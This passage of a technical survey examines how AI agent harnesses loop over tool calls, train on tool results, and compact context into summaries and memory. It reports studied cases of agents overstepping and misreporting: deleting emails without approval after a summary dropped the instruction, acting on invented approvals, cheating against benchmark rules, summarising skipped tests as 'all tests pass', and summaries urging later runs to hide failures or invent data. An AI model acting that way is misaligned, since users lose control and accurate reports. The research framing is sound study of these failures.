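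The role tags are just as broad. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, defines a tool message as one "generated by some program". A program that forwards a question to another language model fits that definition. The user role covers a person's input but is also a "catch-all" for other data. Codex, for example, uses it for a description of the working directory that no user typed. A tag therefore shows only which role the application assigned to the text.

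### How models learn the priority of roles

Role tags affect a model's behavior only through training. The best-documented training teaches models which instruction to follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI's harmony guide ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If the developer asks for answers in French and the user asks for English, the model should answer in French.

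*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews a benchmark on which models did much worse when instructions from different sources conflicted, and explaining this order of priority in the prompt barely helped. The paper concludes from this and other work that models struggle to follow the order reliably without extra training.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does that training. Its rule filters the set of all possible responses by each role's instructions, in order of priority. If a role's instructions would leave no responses, the rule skips them.

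```
B_i = B_{i-1} ∩ C_i    if some response satisfies both
B_i = B_{i-1}          otherwise
```

Here `B_i` is the set of responses still allowed after the `i`-th role, and `C_i` is the set that satisfies that role's instructions. The researchers wrote simple high-priority instructions, such as always answering in valid JSON, so that a short program could check whether a response complied. A second model wrote lower-priority messages that conflicted with them, and the model in training earned a reward for following the higher-priority instruction. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

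The order is meant to determine whose instructions count, not which statements are true, and it would be a poor guide to the latter. If a model used the harmony order to judge truth, its guess about Turin would outrank the weather service's figure, because the model's own messages rank above tool results. OpenAI's Model Spec puts assistant and tool messages together at the bottom, with "No Authority" to give instructions, so its order gives no reason to prefer either figure.

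*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used classifiers trained on models' internal states and found that models identify the speaker largely by style, even when the role tag indicates a different speaker.

### Leaving tool results out of the training loss

Training also treats the two kinds of text differently in a more basic way. In reinforcement learning for agents, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model's choices in the better attempts more likely. But each attempt is a mixture of the model's tokens and the tools'. Developers commonly apply a *loss mask*, which excludes the tools' tokens from the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. In simplified form:

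```
mask_i = 1 if the model wrote token i, and 0 if it came from a tool
loss = - Σ mask_i · A · log p(token_i | all earlier tokens) / Σ mask_i
```

`A` measures how much better the attempt scored than the others at the same task. In the two-cities run, the model's thought, its two calls and its answer would count towards the loss, but the line reporting 9 °C in Leeds would not. That line would still be among the "earlier tokens" on which the model's later choices depend, so the model learns to use tool results without learning to produce them.

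Jiang and colleagues call masking typical and explain that training on text from outside the model can be unstable. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, adds that without a mask the model would learn to predict the rows a database returns. It might then memorise the contents of the training databases instead of learning how to inspect a new one.

The mask is zero for both true and false results, so the model can't learn from it whether a result is correct. The model learns to doubt a tool only if doubting it leads to better scores. If a training environment's tools are always reliable, the model has little opportunity to learn caution from its scores.

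Developers mask tool results in supervised fine-tuning too, where a model learns by imitating recorded runs. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested whether masking is the best preparation for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded command-line sessions, in which the computer's output made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each model learned only from the actions, and the other also learned to predict the output. All the versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, with the output masked.

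After fine-tuning, the two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.5% and 4.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. After reinforcement learning, the version that had learned to predict output solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, and the other solved 5.6%. On a separate set of code-editing tasks, they scored 13.9% and 9.7%. Results for the larger model were more mixed. Predicting output lowered its success on a single Terminal-Bench attempt from 12.3% to 11.0%, but raised its chance of solving a task at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. The error estimates reflect variation between attempts by the same trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training.

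The models also became worse at predicting the computer's output when they were fine-tuned on actions alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model chooses better commands if it can anticipate their effects. That seems reasonable, although a model that predicts output well is also well equipped to invent convincing output. The experiments measured how many tasks the models solved and did not count invented results, so they don't show whether the extra training makes invention more or less common.

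## How current agents vary the loop

Most working agents modify the seven-line loop in some way. The model may plan before it acts, test what it produces, start again after a failure, try several continuations, or pass part of the job to a second run of the model. Most of these changes are meant to save tokens or solve more tasks. They also change what the model reads on its next call, and several put the model's own text where the basic loop would have put a tool result.

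### Thirteen coding agents compared

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, chosen from 22 candidates because they were specific to programming, had readable code and differed clearly in design. Rombaut traced the main loop in one fixed version of each agent with help from AI coding assistants, and checked their observations against the code. One person made all the classifications and ran no benchmarks, so the study describes designs without ranking them.

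| Main control structure | Agents |
|---|---|
| Sequential ReAct loop | SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex, Gemini CLI, mini-swe-agent, Cline, OpenCode |
| Separate phases with different tools | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Tree search | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |
| Loop in which the user starts each round | Aider |
| Fixed pipeline | Agentless |

Seven of the 13 agents use a sequential ReAct loop as their main structure, but 11 combine several kinds of loop. Only mini-swe-agent and Agentless come close to using a single kind. In Moatless Tools, the same one-step agent can run in an ordinary loop or inside a tree search, depending on a setting.

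The number of tools an agent gives its model ranges from 0 to 37. Aider gives the model none. The user chooses the files, and the program extracts edits from the model's text. Moatless Tools defines 37, of which a typical session uses about 15. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do, since mini-swe-agent reads, searches, edits and runs code with a single command shell.

### Planning before any result arrives

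A plan-then-execute agent writes its steps first and carries them out afterwards. *ReWOO* (2023), whose name is short for "reasoning without observation", takes this furthest. As *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024) describes it, a Planner writes the whole plan before any tool has responded, a Worker runs the tools, and a Solver reads the plan together with the evidence and answers. The two-cities question would go like this:

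```
Planner (model):    E1 = get_weather("Leeds"),  E2 = get_weather("Turin")
Worker (program):   E1 = 9 °C, light rain,      E2 = 14 °C, clear
Solver (model):     reads the question, the plan, E1 and E2, then answers
```

The saving comes from not rereading the history at every step. Suppose the instructions take `C` tokens and each of `n` tool calls adds `k` more. Ignoring differences between the prompts, the model reads:

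```
ReAct:   (n+1)·C + k·n(n+1)/2
ReWOO:   2·C + n·k
```

With 10 tool calls, 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens per call, the model would process 38,500 input tokens under ReAct and 7,000 under ReWOO. *ReWOO* appeared in 2023, and prompt caching now closes most of this gap, because the provider would have to process only about 6,000 new tokens for ReAct. ReAct would still call the model 11 times, while ReWOO would call it twice.

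In exchange, the Planner can't react to what the tools return. For the Colorado question, its plan would need a step that pulls the name "High Plains" out of a lookup result. A language model is the obvious tool for that step, but using one would put model-written text among the evidence.

*ReWOO* also reports that the method holds up relatively well when tools fail. A failed call can't disrupt a plan that already exists. But the Solver then receives a description of the missing evidence without the evidence itself, and it can fill the gap from memory, as PaLM did with the board game San Marco. If the guess happens to be right, a benchmark that scores only the final answer would count it as robustness to tool failure.

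Today's coding agents usually plan later in the process. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe all have a read-only planning mode that lets the model inspect the project before it proposes changes. In Mistral Vibe, the plan is the only file the model may write in this mode, and the harness requests a review before it allows other edits. The model can therefore base its plan on the project's actual files, but the plan may still contain a wrong claim about one of them, and a user who approves the proposed changes may not have checked that claim.

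### Testing and repairing

In Aider's inner loop, the model writes an edit, and Aider applies it, runs a linter (a program that flags likely errors) and any tests, and sends failures back to the model. By default, Aider allows three such corrections. OpenCode similarly adds the code editor's error reports to the result of every edit.

Here the next model call relies on an error message that the model didn't write, and the message often names the faulty line. The check is weaker if the model also wrote the tests, since it may have misread the request the same way when writing the code and the tests. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that encouraged or discouraged test-writing changed the share of solved problems by at most 2.6 percentage points. Tests written by the same model may add little information, or the agents may have found other ways to check their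 work.

Some editing tools return results that don't match the edit the model requested. When Agentless runs on Anthropic's models, the model calls an editing tool and always receives "File is successfully edited", whatever it sent. Agentless uses the call only to get edits in a convenient format, and applies them later. In Gemini CLI, if the text that the model wants to replace doesn't match the file, the tool can use a language model to repair the request. The result may then describe a different edit from the one in the original call.

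### Retrying with written notes

A test failure at least describes what went wrong. Often an agent learns only that an attempt failed. *Reflexion* (2023) has the model write its own explanation and read it on the next attempt:

```
repeat:
    history = attempt the task, with the notes in context
    score = evaluate(history)
    if the score is good enough: stop
    note = model(history, score)
    add note to the notes
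```

The method involves no training, so it takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. *Reflexion* reports improvements over strong baselines of 22 percentage points on ALFWorld in 12 rounds, 20% on HotpotQA, and up to 11% on a set of Python programming tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) applies a more recent version of the idea to a ReAct agent that controls household devices. The system scores the history after each action, writes a new plan whenever the score is zero, and keeps only the three most recent plans.

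A pass-or-fail score gives the model one bit of information, and the model generates the rest of the note itself. Suppose an attempt failed because the agent misread a date, but the model writes that it used the wrong search term. The next attempt starts with that wrong diagnosis in its context, written as a lesson from experience. Acting again and receiving another score may expose the mistake. But the reported gains are measured in solved tasks, so they show that the notes helped overall, but not how many were correct.

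On a benchmark, the score can come from an answer key or a simulator. In ordinary use, there may be neither. If the developer has a model do the scoring instead, both the score and the explanation are model output.

SWE-agent can retry a task without passing notes between attempts. It makes several complete attempts, possibly with different models, and a reviewer model chooses among them. Without notes, an attempt can't be misled by an earlier mistaken diagnosis or build on a useful one.

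### Searching over several continuations

Tree search keeps several partial runs available and decides which one to extend. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program selects a branch, adds a step, estimates the outcome, and updates the average score of every earlier step on that branch. *SYMPHONY* (2026), a planning system that combines different language models, gives the usual rule for selection. The program picks the branch `s` with the highest value of:

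```
Q(s) + c · sqrt( ln N(p) / N(s) )
```

`Q(s)` is the branch's average score, `N(s)` is its number of visits, and `N(p)` is its parent's number of visits. The constant `c` sets how much the search favours rarely visited branches. If `c` is 1 and the parent has 10 visits, a branch that averages 0.6 over eight visits gets a value of 1.14, while one that averages 0.5 over two visits gets 1.57, so the search tries the second branch next.

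The search can recover from a bad early choice, which a single ReAct run often fails to do. It also needs a source for `Q`. In Moatless Tools, a value function, which may be a language model, rates each step from −100 to 100. The program then averages the ratings, and the average doesn't indicate whether a test ever ran or the ratings were only a model's opinion of the patch.

During its search, DARS-Agent shows a model several possible actions and asks it to choose, without using numerical scores. Rombaut points out that the same model proposed the actions, so it judges them with the same biases. A separately trained reviewer picks the final patch. To return to an earlier branch, DARS-Agent resets its container and replays every command from the start, so the results on each branch come from real execution.

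*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) replaces execution with prediction. The model proposes several actions, then predicts the state that each would produce. In a maths problem, an action is a subquestion. The search builds a tree from these predicted states and selects one path through it. This helps when real actions are expensive or hard to undo, and a maths problem may need no outside facts. But the predictions can be wrong. A robot's planner could continue a branch as if the robot had picked up a sponge that is in fact on the floor.

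Agentless generates 20 patches independently by default, rather than searching a tree, and chooses one by majority vote. Voting helps against random errors, but if most of the patches are based on the same wrong diagnosis of the bug, the vote will select one of those patches.

### Tool calls written as code

The worked example needed one model call for each city. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced CodeAct, in which the model writes a Python program as its action and reads the program's output as the observation. One program can call several tools, loop over their results and pass values between them. Compared with calls in text or JSON, CodeAct raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer actions, though for most models the paper describes the results as comparable or better.

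Production harnesses have since adopted the idea. Codex can run tool calls as code in V8, a JavaScript engine. OpenCode has an experimental mode that replaces its list of MCP tools with a single `execute` tool. This tool runs scripts written by the model, which can call any of the MCP tools, so the context doesn't have to hold a description of every tool.

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey, argue that code suits agents because a harness can run it, inspect it and keep its state between steps. Language models are often good at proposing a calculation and unreliable at carrying it out, so handing the calculation to an interpreter removes a common source of error. But the interpreter also runs any assumption that the model wrote into the program. Suppose the two-cities agent writes this:

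```
temps = {}
for city in ["Leeds", "Turin"]:
    try:
        temps[city] = get_weather(city).celsius
    except Exception:
        temps[city] = 14
print(max(temps, key=temps.get))
```

If the weather service works for Leeds and fails for Turin, the program substitutes 14 and prints "Turin". The harness adds that word to the context as a tool result. The 14 is still visible in the program above it, but the result doesn't include the temperatures or the failure. With ordinary tool calls, the model would have read an error message and had to decide what to do.

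Fu and colleagues list verification under incomplete feedback as an open problem. In this example, the only feedback the agent received was that the program ran without an error.

### Sub-agents

Five of the 13 agents that Rombaut studied can start a sub-agent. So can nine of the 11 harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, counting an optional extension. The parent agent calls a tool and writes the sub-agent's assignment as the argument. The harness then starts another model run, usually with a fresh context and its own loop, and returns that run's final message to the parent as a tool result.

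A sub-agent may read fifty files to find one function, but it adds only a short report to the parent's context. Several sub-agents can also work at once. In Anthropic's account of its research system, cited by Barbaste and colleagues, a lead agent with parallel sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also cautioned that most coding tasks have less work that can run in parallel than research does.

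With only a short report, the parent also can't see the evidence behind it. If the two-cities agent asks a sub-agent for the weather in Turin, the reply might be "14 °C, clear", as in line 7 of the worked example. The parent can't tell from this reply whether the sub-agent called the weather service or guessed, because only the sub-agent's own context shows that.

Harnesses handle the exchange in different ways:

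- OpenCode returns only the sub-agent's final text, inside a pair of tags. If the sub-agent was running in the background, the harness inserts its result as a user message, although no user wrote it.
- Codex can give a sub-agent some or all of the parent's history. It keeps the instructions, the user's messages and the parent's final answers, and removes the intermediate tool calls and reasoning. The sub-agent can therefore inherit a conclusion without the calls that led to it.
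- Gemini CLI gives a sub-agent that has run out of time one last turn to produce an answer. The parent may then receive a conclusion from an unfinished search.

A parent agent can limit the damage by asking its sub-agents for file names and line numbers that it can check. Codex can also start one sub-agent for each row of a table and require every answer to fit a schema. As with MCP results, the schema constrains the answer's form but doesn't show where its content came from.

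### Guards before the agent may stop

Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, can keep the loop running when the model tries to finish. If the agent has changed code files and the harness finds no fresh evidence that the changes were verified, it turns the model's final message into a continuation. Barbaste and colleagues describe this as Aider's repair loop moved to the end of the run, where it adds much less overhead because it runs once.

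Only a modified code file triggers the guard in Hermes. If the agent in Bolin's example had claimed to add `architecture.md` without changing anything, the guard would have let the false message through.

OpenHands has a broader check in its `/goal` feature. After a run finishes, a language model judges the transcript and either stops or sends the agent a further prompt. The judge could detect that no tool call wrote the file, but it could also accept the agent's closing summary, which is in the same transcript. The Hermes guard covers fewer cases but doesn't depend on how convincing the summary is.

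Other guards detect when a run is stuck, a failure that Yao and colleagues often saw in ReAct. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Hermes warns the model after two identical failures and can halt after eight, but halting is off by default.

Written instructions to the model cannot replace code that enforces a rule. The description of OpenCode's editing tool tells the model that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this rule and found none.

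### A common loop on separate codebases

Barbaste and colleagues examined fixed July 2026 releases of ten harnesses. For Claude Code, they used a publicly circulated source snapshot from March, which makes that part of the study the hardest to reproduce. They concluded that no harness imports a general agent framework after checking each program's list of required packages and searching its code for import statements. The result surprised them, so they spent several weeks looking for counterexamples and repeated the search three months after the first. They did not trace internal copies of a framework or plugins that load while the program runs.

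Aider and OpenCode come close. Aider can install LlamaIndex, a library for searching documents, to answer questions about its own manual. OpenCode uses Vercel's AI SDK to communicate with models and dispatch tool calls, but the SDK doesn't organise the agent's work.

The result doesn't hold for every coding agent. The two studies together cover 18 systems, six of which appear in both. One of the other 12, Prometheus, runs its control flow on LangGraph, a LangChain library that represents an agent as a graph of steps. The studies also don't cover customer-service bots or internal business tools, where frameworks may be much more common.

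The statement "ReAct dominates agent frameworks" therefore combines two claims with different support. Nearly all of these harnesses use the loop, but each one's programmers wrote it separately. A flaw in LangChain's code would not affect Claude Code or Codex, but a problem caused by accumulating model output and tool results in one context could affect all of them, and replacing the library would not fix it.

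As of July 2026, LangChain's own harness was Deep Agents, which adds a task list, a file system and sub-agents to LangGraph. Companies that made harnesses had also released libraries. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK let developers use Claude Code's tools, loop and context management in their own programs. OpenAI had the Agents SDK, a general library for building agents, and a separate package for controlling Codex.

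Databricks released Omnigent in June 2026 to coordinate other companies' harnesses. It requires both the Claude Agent SDK and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In its main example, an agent running on Claude Code writes no code itself and distributes the work among harnesses from several vendors. The agent's prompt requires the code's writer and reviewer to come from different vendors, but the harness doesn't enforce this.

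## Summaries and memory that replace tool results

Before a long task fills the context window, most harnesses replace older tool results with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. From then on, the agent works from its own account of what the tools returned.

### How fast the context grows

Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and user's request take up 5,000 tokens, each step adds 1,000 more, and the harness calls the model 50 times. The model reads 5,000 tokens on the first call, 6,000 on the second and 54,000 on the last.

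```
input tokens = 50 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 49)
             = 250,000 + 1,225,000
             = 1,475,000
```

In total, the model reads about 27 times as many tokens as the last prompt contains. Prompt caching removes most of the repeated work, but cached tokens still take up space in the context window. At this rate, a window of 200,000 tokens would fill in just under 200 steps.

If the harness replaced the first 25 steps with a 2,000-token summary, the remaining calls would start from 7,000 tokens. The total would fall to 930,000, including the 30,000 tokens the model reads to write the summary. Real savings can be much smaller. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls, and the rewritten prompts could no longer use the provider's cache.

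Long contexts can also make a model less accurate. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported losses of 13.9% to 85% as inputs get longer, even when all the relevant information is still there.

### What takes the place of the old text

| Method | What the model reads afterwards |
|---|---|
| Dropping old results | the earlier tool calls, with a placeholder where each result was |
| Sliding window | only the most recent steps |
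| Summary | a model's account of the earlier steps, often followed by the latest steps word for word |
| Reset with a handover note | a fresh context containing a note from the previous run |
| Files the agent keeps | whatever the agent wrote down and later reopens |
| Memory across sessions | notes from earlier tasks |

Dropping results and sliding the window don't need a model call. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of dropping in which the harness keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces anything older with a notice. The model can then see that a result is missing and which call produced it. A sliding window leaves no such notice, and it can lower performance. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with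 its full history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% with a sliding window.

Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied use a model to write a summary once the context passes a threshold. They differ in what they keep alongside the summary. Gemini CLI keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word, Mistral Vibe restores the user's earlier messages, and Claude Code restores up to five files. OpenCode gives the model the previous summary to update, so later summaries are based partly on earlier ones.

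Codex has replaced its readable summary with one that users can't fully read. In an early version, according to Bolin, the user typed `/compact` and the model wrote a summary that became the new input. Codex now compacts automatically through an OpenAI endpoint that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. It may well hold more information than a page of prose could, but users can't read it to check whether it includes a particular test result.

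A reset goes further than compaction because the harness clears the context and starts a new agent with a structured note about the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit. Compaction alone didn't fix this "context anxiety". Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this behavior, so Anthropic removed the resets and relied on automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight". With both methods, the agent continues from text that a model wrote about the tool results, and after a reset it may have little else.

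### How "212 passed, 3 skipped" becomes "all tests pass"

Suppose a coding agent is changing how an online shop stores its orders. It runs the tests, and the log ends with "212 passed, 3 skipped". The three skipped tests need a database that isn't running. The harness then compacts the context, and the model's summary includes "all tests pass". This is a natural way to shorten the log, since no test failed.

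Ten steps and several edits later, the user asks whether the change is safe to release. That sentence is now the only evidence about the tests in the context. The agent says yes, even though the three tests that would have exercised the order database have never run.

The agent could still recover most of what the summary left out:

| Missing detail | How to recover it |
|---|---|
| How many tests pass now | run the tests again |
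| Which tests the program skips, and why | run them again with an option that lists skipped tests |
| What the tests reported before the later edits | reopen a saved log, or restore the old code and the old conditions and rerun |
| Which version of the code the tests ran on | match a saved log to the project's version history |
| Whether the sentence came from a test run at all | reread the original tool calls and results, if the harness kept them |

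The last row is the most serious. A model could write the same sentence after a run in which all 215 tests passed, or after predicting that they would pass without running any. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the general point in one line, where `C` is the compaction step and `H1` and `H2` are two histories:

```
C(H1) = C(H2)   although   H1 ≠ H2
```

An agent that has only the compacted text can't tell which history produced it. It could run the tests again to find out whether they pass, and a careful agent would do so before a release, but nothing in "all tests pass" suggests that anything is missing. Tests are also easier to repeat than most tool calls. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and an agent shouldn't repeat a payment to recover the receipt.

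### What summaries leave out

According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases first, and "3 skipped" is both a number and an exception. Facts can also disappear all at once. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tracked a block of ten facts through repeated compactions of a coding agent's context, and every summary contained either all ten or none.

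The best measurements of what summaries lose concern users' instructions, which, like tool results that can't be reproduced, often exist only in the context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction explains much of the effect but not all. In the researchers' larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. A separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary raised this above 90%.

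Salle and colleagues found a similar loss in much longer tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not going online. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

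Little of this showed up in the benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues argue that compaction does little harm on such benchmarks because the agent's work is in files that it can reopen, but the rules are not in files. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions on how to work and 36.8% of their instructions on what to leave alone.

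### What summaries add

Summary prompts usually call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of what has happened. Min and Chen found this in 21 of the 29 prompts they collected from widely used agent systems. The model therefore has to reason about the task while it summarises, and its conclusions end up in the same list as the facts.

Min and Chen then split 667 summaries into 26,881 entries and used a second model to judge whether each entry had a source in a tool result or an earlier summary. It found no source for 17.9% of them. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 67.7% for open to-do items and 86.1% for pending user requests. The last two figures are inflated because the user's original request didn't count as a source, so an entry that only restated the task counted as unsupported.

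In 29 of the 35 failed runs analyzed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, and 3 contradicted a tool result. In a separate case, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation from yes to no. The summary recorded the request as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. This happened in two of three runs. In the third, the summary contained the same entry, but the agent made the correct change.

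Removing the entries without a source raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. But a missing source is poor evidence that an entry is false, since 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. The problem is that an agent reading the summary can't tell the model's guesses from tool results, and some of the wrong guesses are instructions.

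Invented permissions are rarer, but they can be more dangerous. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open models simulated office and coding tasks with a fixed list of what each agent was allowed to do. On new test tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained a false approval. In one case, a manager approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still recorded it. Chu reran the agents from the point of compaction with the false approvals replaced by neutral filler, and unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Invented restrictions were about as common as false approvals or more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%, but the planned test found no clear effect from removing them.

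Chu also cites figures from OpenAI's training runs. In 2.15% of cases for one model and 0.27% for another, OpenAI flagged summaries with instructions for the next run to hide failures or invent missing data.

### Mistaking a summary for a finding

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) traces what happens when a summary contradicts something the agent had already worked out. The study started from a real session in Pi, a small coding harness. The user wanted text copied from Pi with the mouse to come out without stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, found that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function and decided to take that approach. After the harness compacted the context, the agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that its earlier approach was impossible.

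Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and changed only the method.

| What the agent kept | Runs that followed the original plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| A summary by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A mechanical digest of the session | 12 of 35 |
| All its own visible text, word for word, with a tool for searching the full log | 24 of 35 |

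In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model stated flatly that an extension couldn't intercept the copy function. Some agents then treated this as their own discovery. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no public interface allowed it. Another quoted the summary as its source but still considered the matter settled. Agents checked some of the summaries' other claims, mostly ones they could test quickly.

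These results come from one session, and the researchers designed the method that did best. The model writing the summary also never saw the private reasoning that contained the decision, so summarising can't fully explain the failures. The false claim didn't predict which Qwen runs would abandon the plan, since several agents reversed the claim after rereading the code. The result was starker with GPT-6.1 Terra, which followed the plan in none of 20 runs with summaries, but in 14 of 20 when it kept the earlier visible text, even though it couldn't search the earlier reasoning.

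### Notes that outlast the task

Some harnesses also carry notes from one session to the next. In Codex, a background process extracts memories from recent sessions, and a sub-agent automatically merges them into files. Gemini CLI puts proposed notes in an inbox for the user to review. A false sentence in such a file can affect tasks unrelated to the one that produced it.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the risk of relying on notes. In the study, 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island. The context and the island reset every hour, so the agents could carry forward only what they had written in their files. The notes helped in a later building test, where eight of the 13 agents made more than two five-block towers, compared with two of 13 newcomers.

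One agent, however, had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent's score for the tallest tower rose significantly. Another agent had noted that a rock couldn't be placed, but it happened to try again at a different height and succeeded. An agent is less likely to find out that a note is wrong if the note discourages it from trying.

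Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied how such errors accumulate. Their agents answered questions using records from a store and added each answer to the same store, which never deleted anything. If `f` is the false share of the store, `G(f)` the chance that the next record is false and `n` the number of records, then on average:

```
change in f = (G(f) - f) / n
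```

The share of false records in the store grows whenever the records the agent adds are false more often than those already there. When 90% of the starting records were false, most runs ended with records that were either mostly true or almost entirely false. All 20 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs ended with almost entirely false records. On real facts from Wikidata, models copied a unanimous false answer 71% of the time when they had known little about the fact beforehand, and 41% of the time when they had known it well.

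The researchers planted the false records and retrieved records at random, and a more realistic search method changed the rate of false endings by 50 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't show how often deployed agents reach false endings. It does show that the direction was usually set within the first few steps, so the timing of outside evidence mattered more than the amount.

### Discarded mistakes and saved logs

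Cutting the context can also remove errors. Once the weather service has corrected the model's guess about Turin, for example, a good summary would keep only the service's figure. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a harness that waits for the window to fill leaves outdated and mistaken text in the context for many steps, and models can do better when they no longer see their past errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a method that cut peak context size by 26% to 54% and improved task success on three benchmarks. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points, but it also raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23% among weaker agents prone to stopping early.

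A harness can shorten the context without deleting the original history. When Hermes compacts a session, it keeps the old history by closing that session and opening a new one linked to it. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a complete log outside the context, and the agent can fetch any part of it with `getEvents()`. In the test example, this would retrieve "212 passed, 3 skipped" exactly as the tool returned it.

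Access to the original record helps agents answer questions about specific facts. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), agents that could retrieve dropped facts recalled about 95% of them however often compaction occurred, roughly 50 percentage points more than agents whose summaries overwrote the originals. But in Salle and colleagues' long tasks, saving the full history to a file never did better than a plain summary, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark from 0.38 to about 0.24.

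The difference is probably that nobody asks the question in a long task, so the agent has to notice the gap itself. With Woolford and Suzuki's method, 26 of the 35 agents searched the log, but only eight of their 37 searches concerned earlier decisions. Six of those returned the lost plan, and five of the six agents then followed it. An agent using the mechanical digest also searched its log, but it recovered only its old searches and file reads, not the conclusions it had drawn from them. It wrote "Now I have the complete context" and built a keyboard shortcut instead.

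## What self-referential justification is

*Self-referential justification* occurs when an agent or its user accepts the model's claim because of support that traces back to model output, with no independent evidence added along the way. The two-cities agent would do this if it later treated its guess of 14 °C for Turin as a measurement.

Tracing a claim's support means asking what the claim rests on, then asking the same of each answer. In the original run, the conclusion that Turin is warmer rests on a comparison the model made, and the comparison rests on two readings from the weather service, so the trace ends outside the model's reasoning. In the version where the model guesses the Turin figure, only the Leeds figure traces back to a reading. The conclusion needs both figures, so it is no better supported than the guess.

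"Independent" can be given an exact sense in probability. Suppose the model writes a claim, and a second text supporting it turns up later. The second text adds nothing if, given the first, it was equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false:

```
if    P(second text | first text, claim true) = P(second text | first text, claim false)
then  P(claim | first text, second text) = P(claim | first text)
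```

For example, suppose "yes" and "no" seem equally likely answers to some question, and the model's memory is right 70% of the time on questions like it. A person who reads the model's answer should be 70% confident in it, and should still be 70% confident after finding a copy of that answer in a file. Someone who mistook the copy for a second, independent report that was equally reliable would become 84% confident without having any new evidence.

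The model's original, unaided answer of 70% can still be informative, because a model learns a good deal about the world in training. But it is a mistake to count that answer twice or to treat it as a measurement.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, give a related account in terms of *warrant*, which is what makes a claim deserve belief. They write the warrant for a proposition `P` as a pair:

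```
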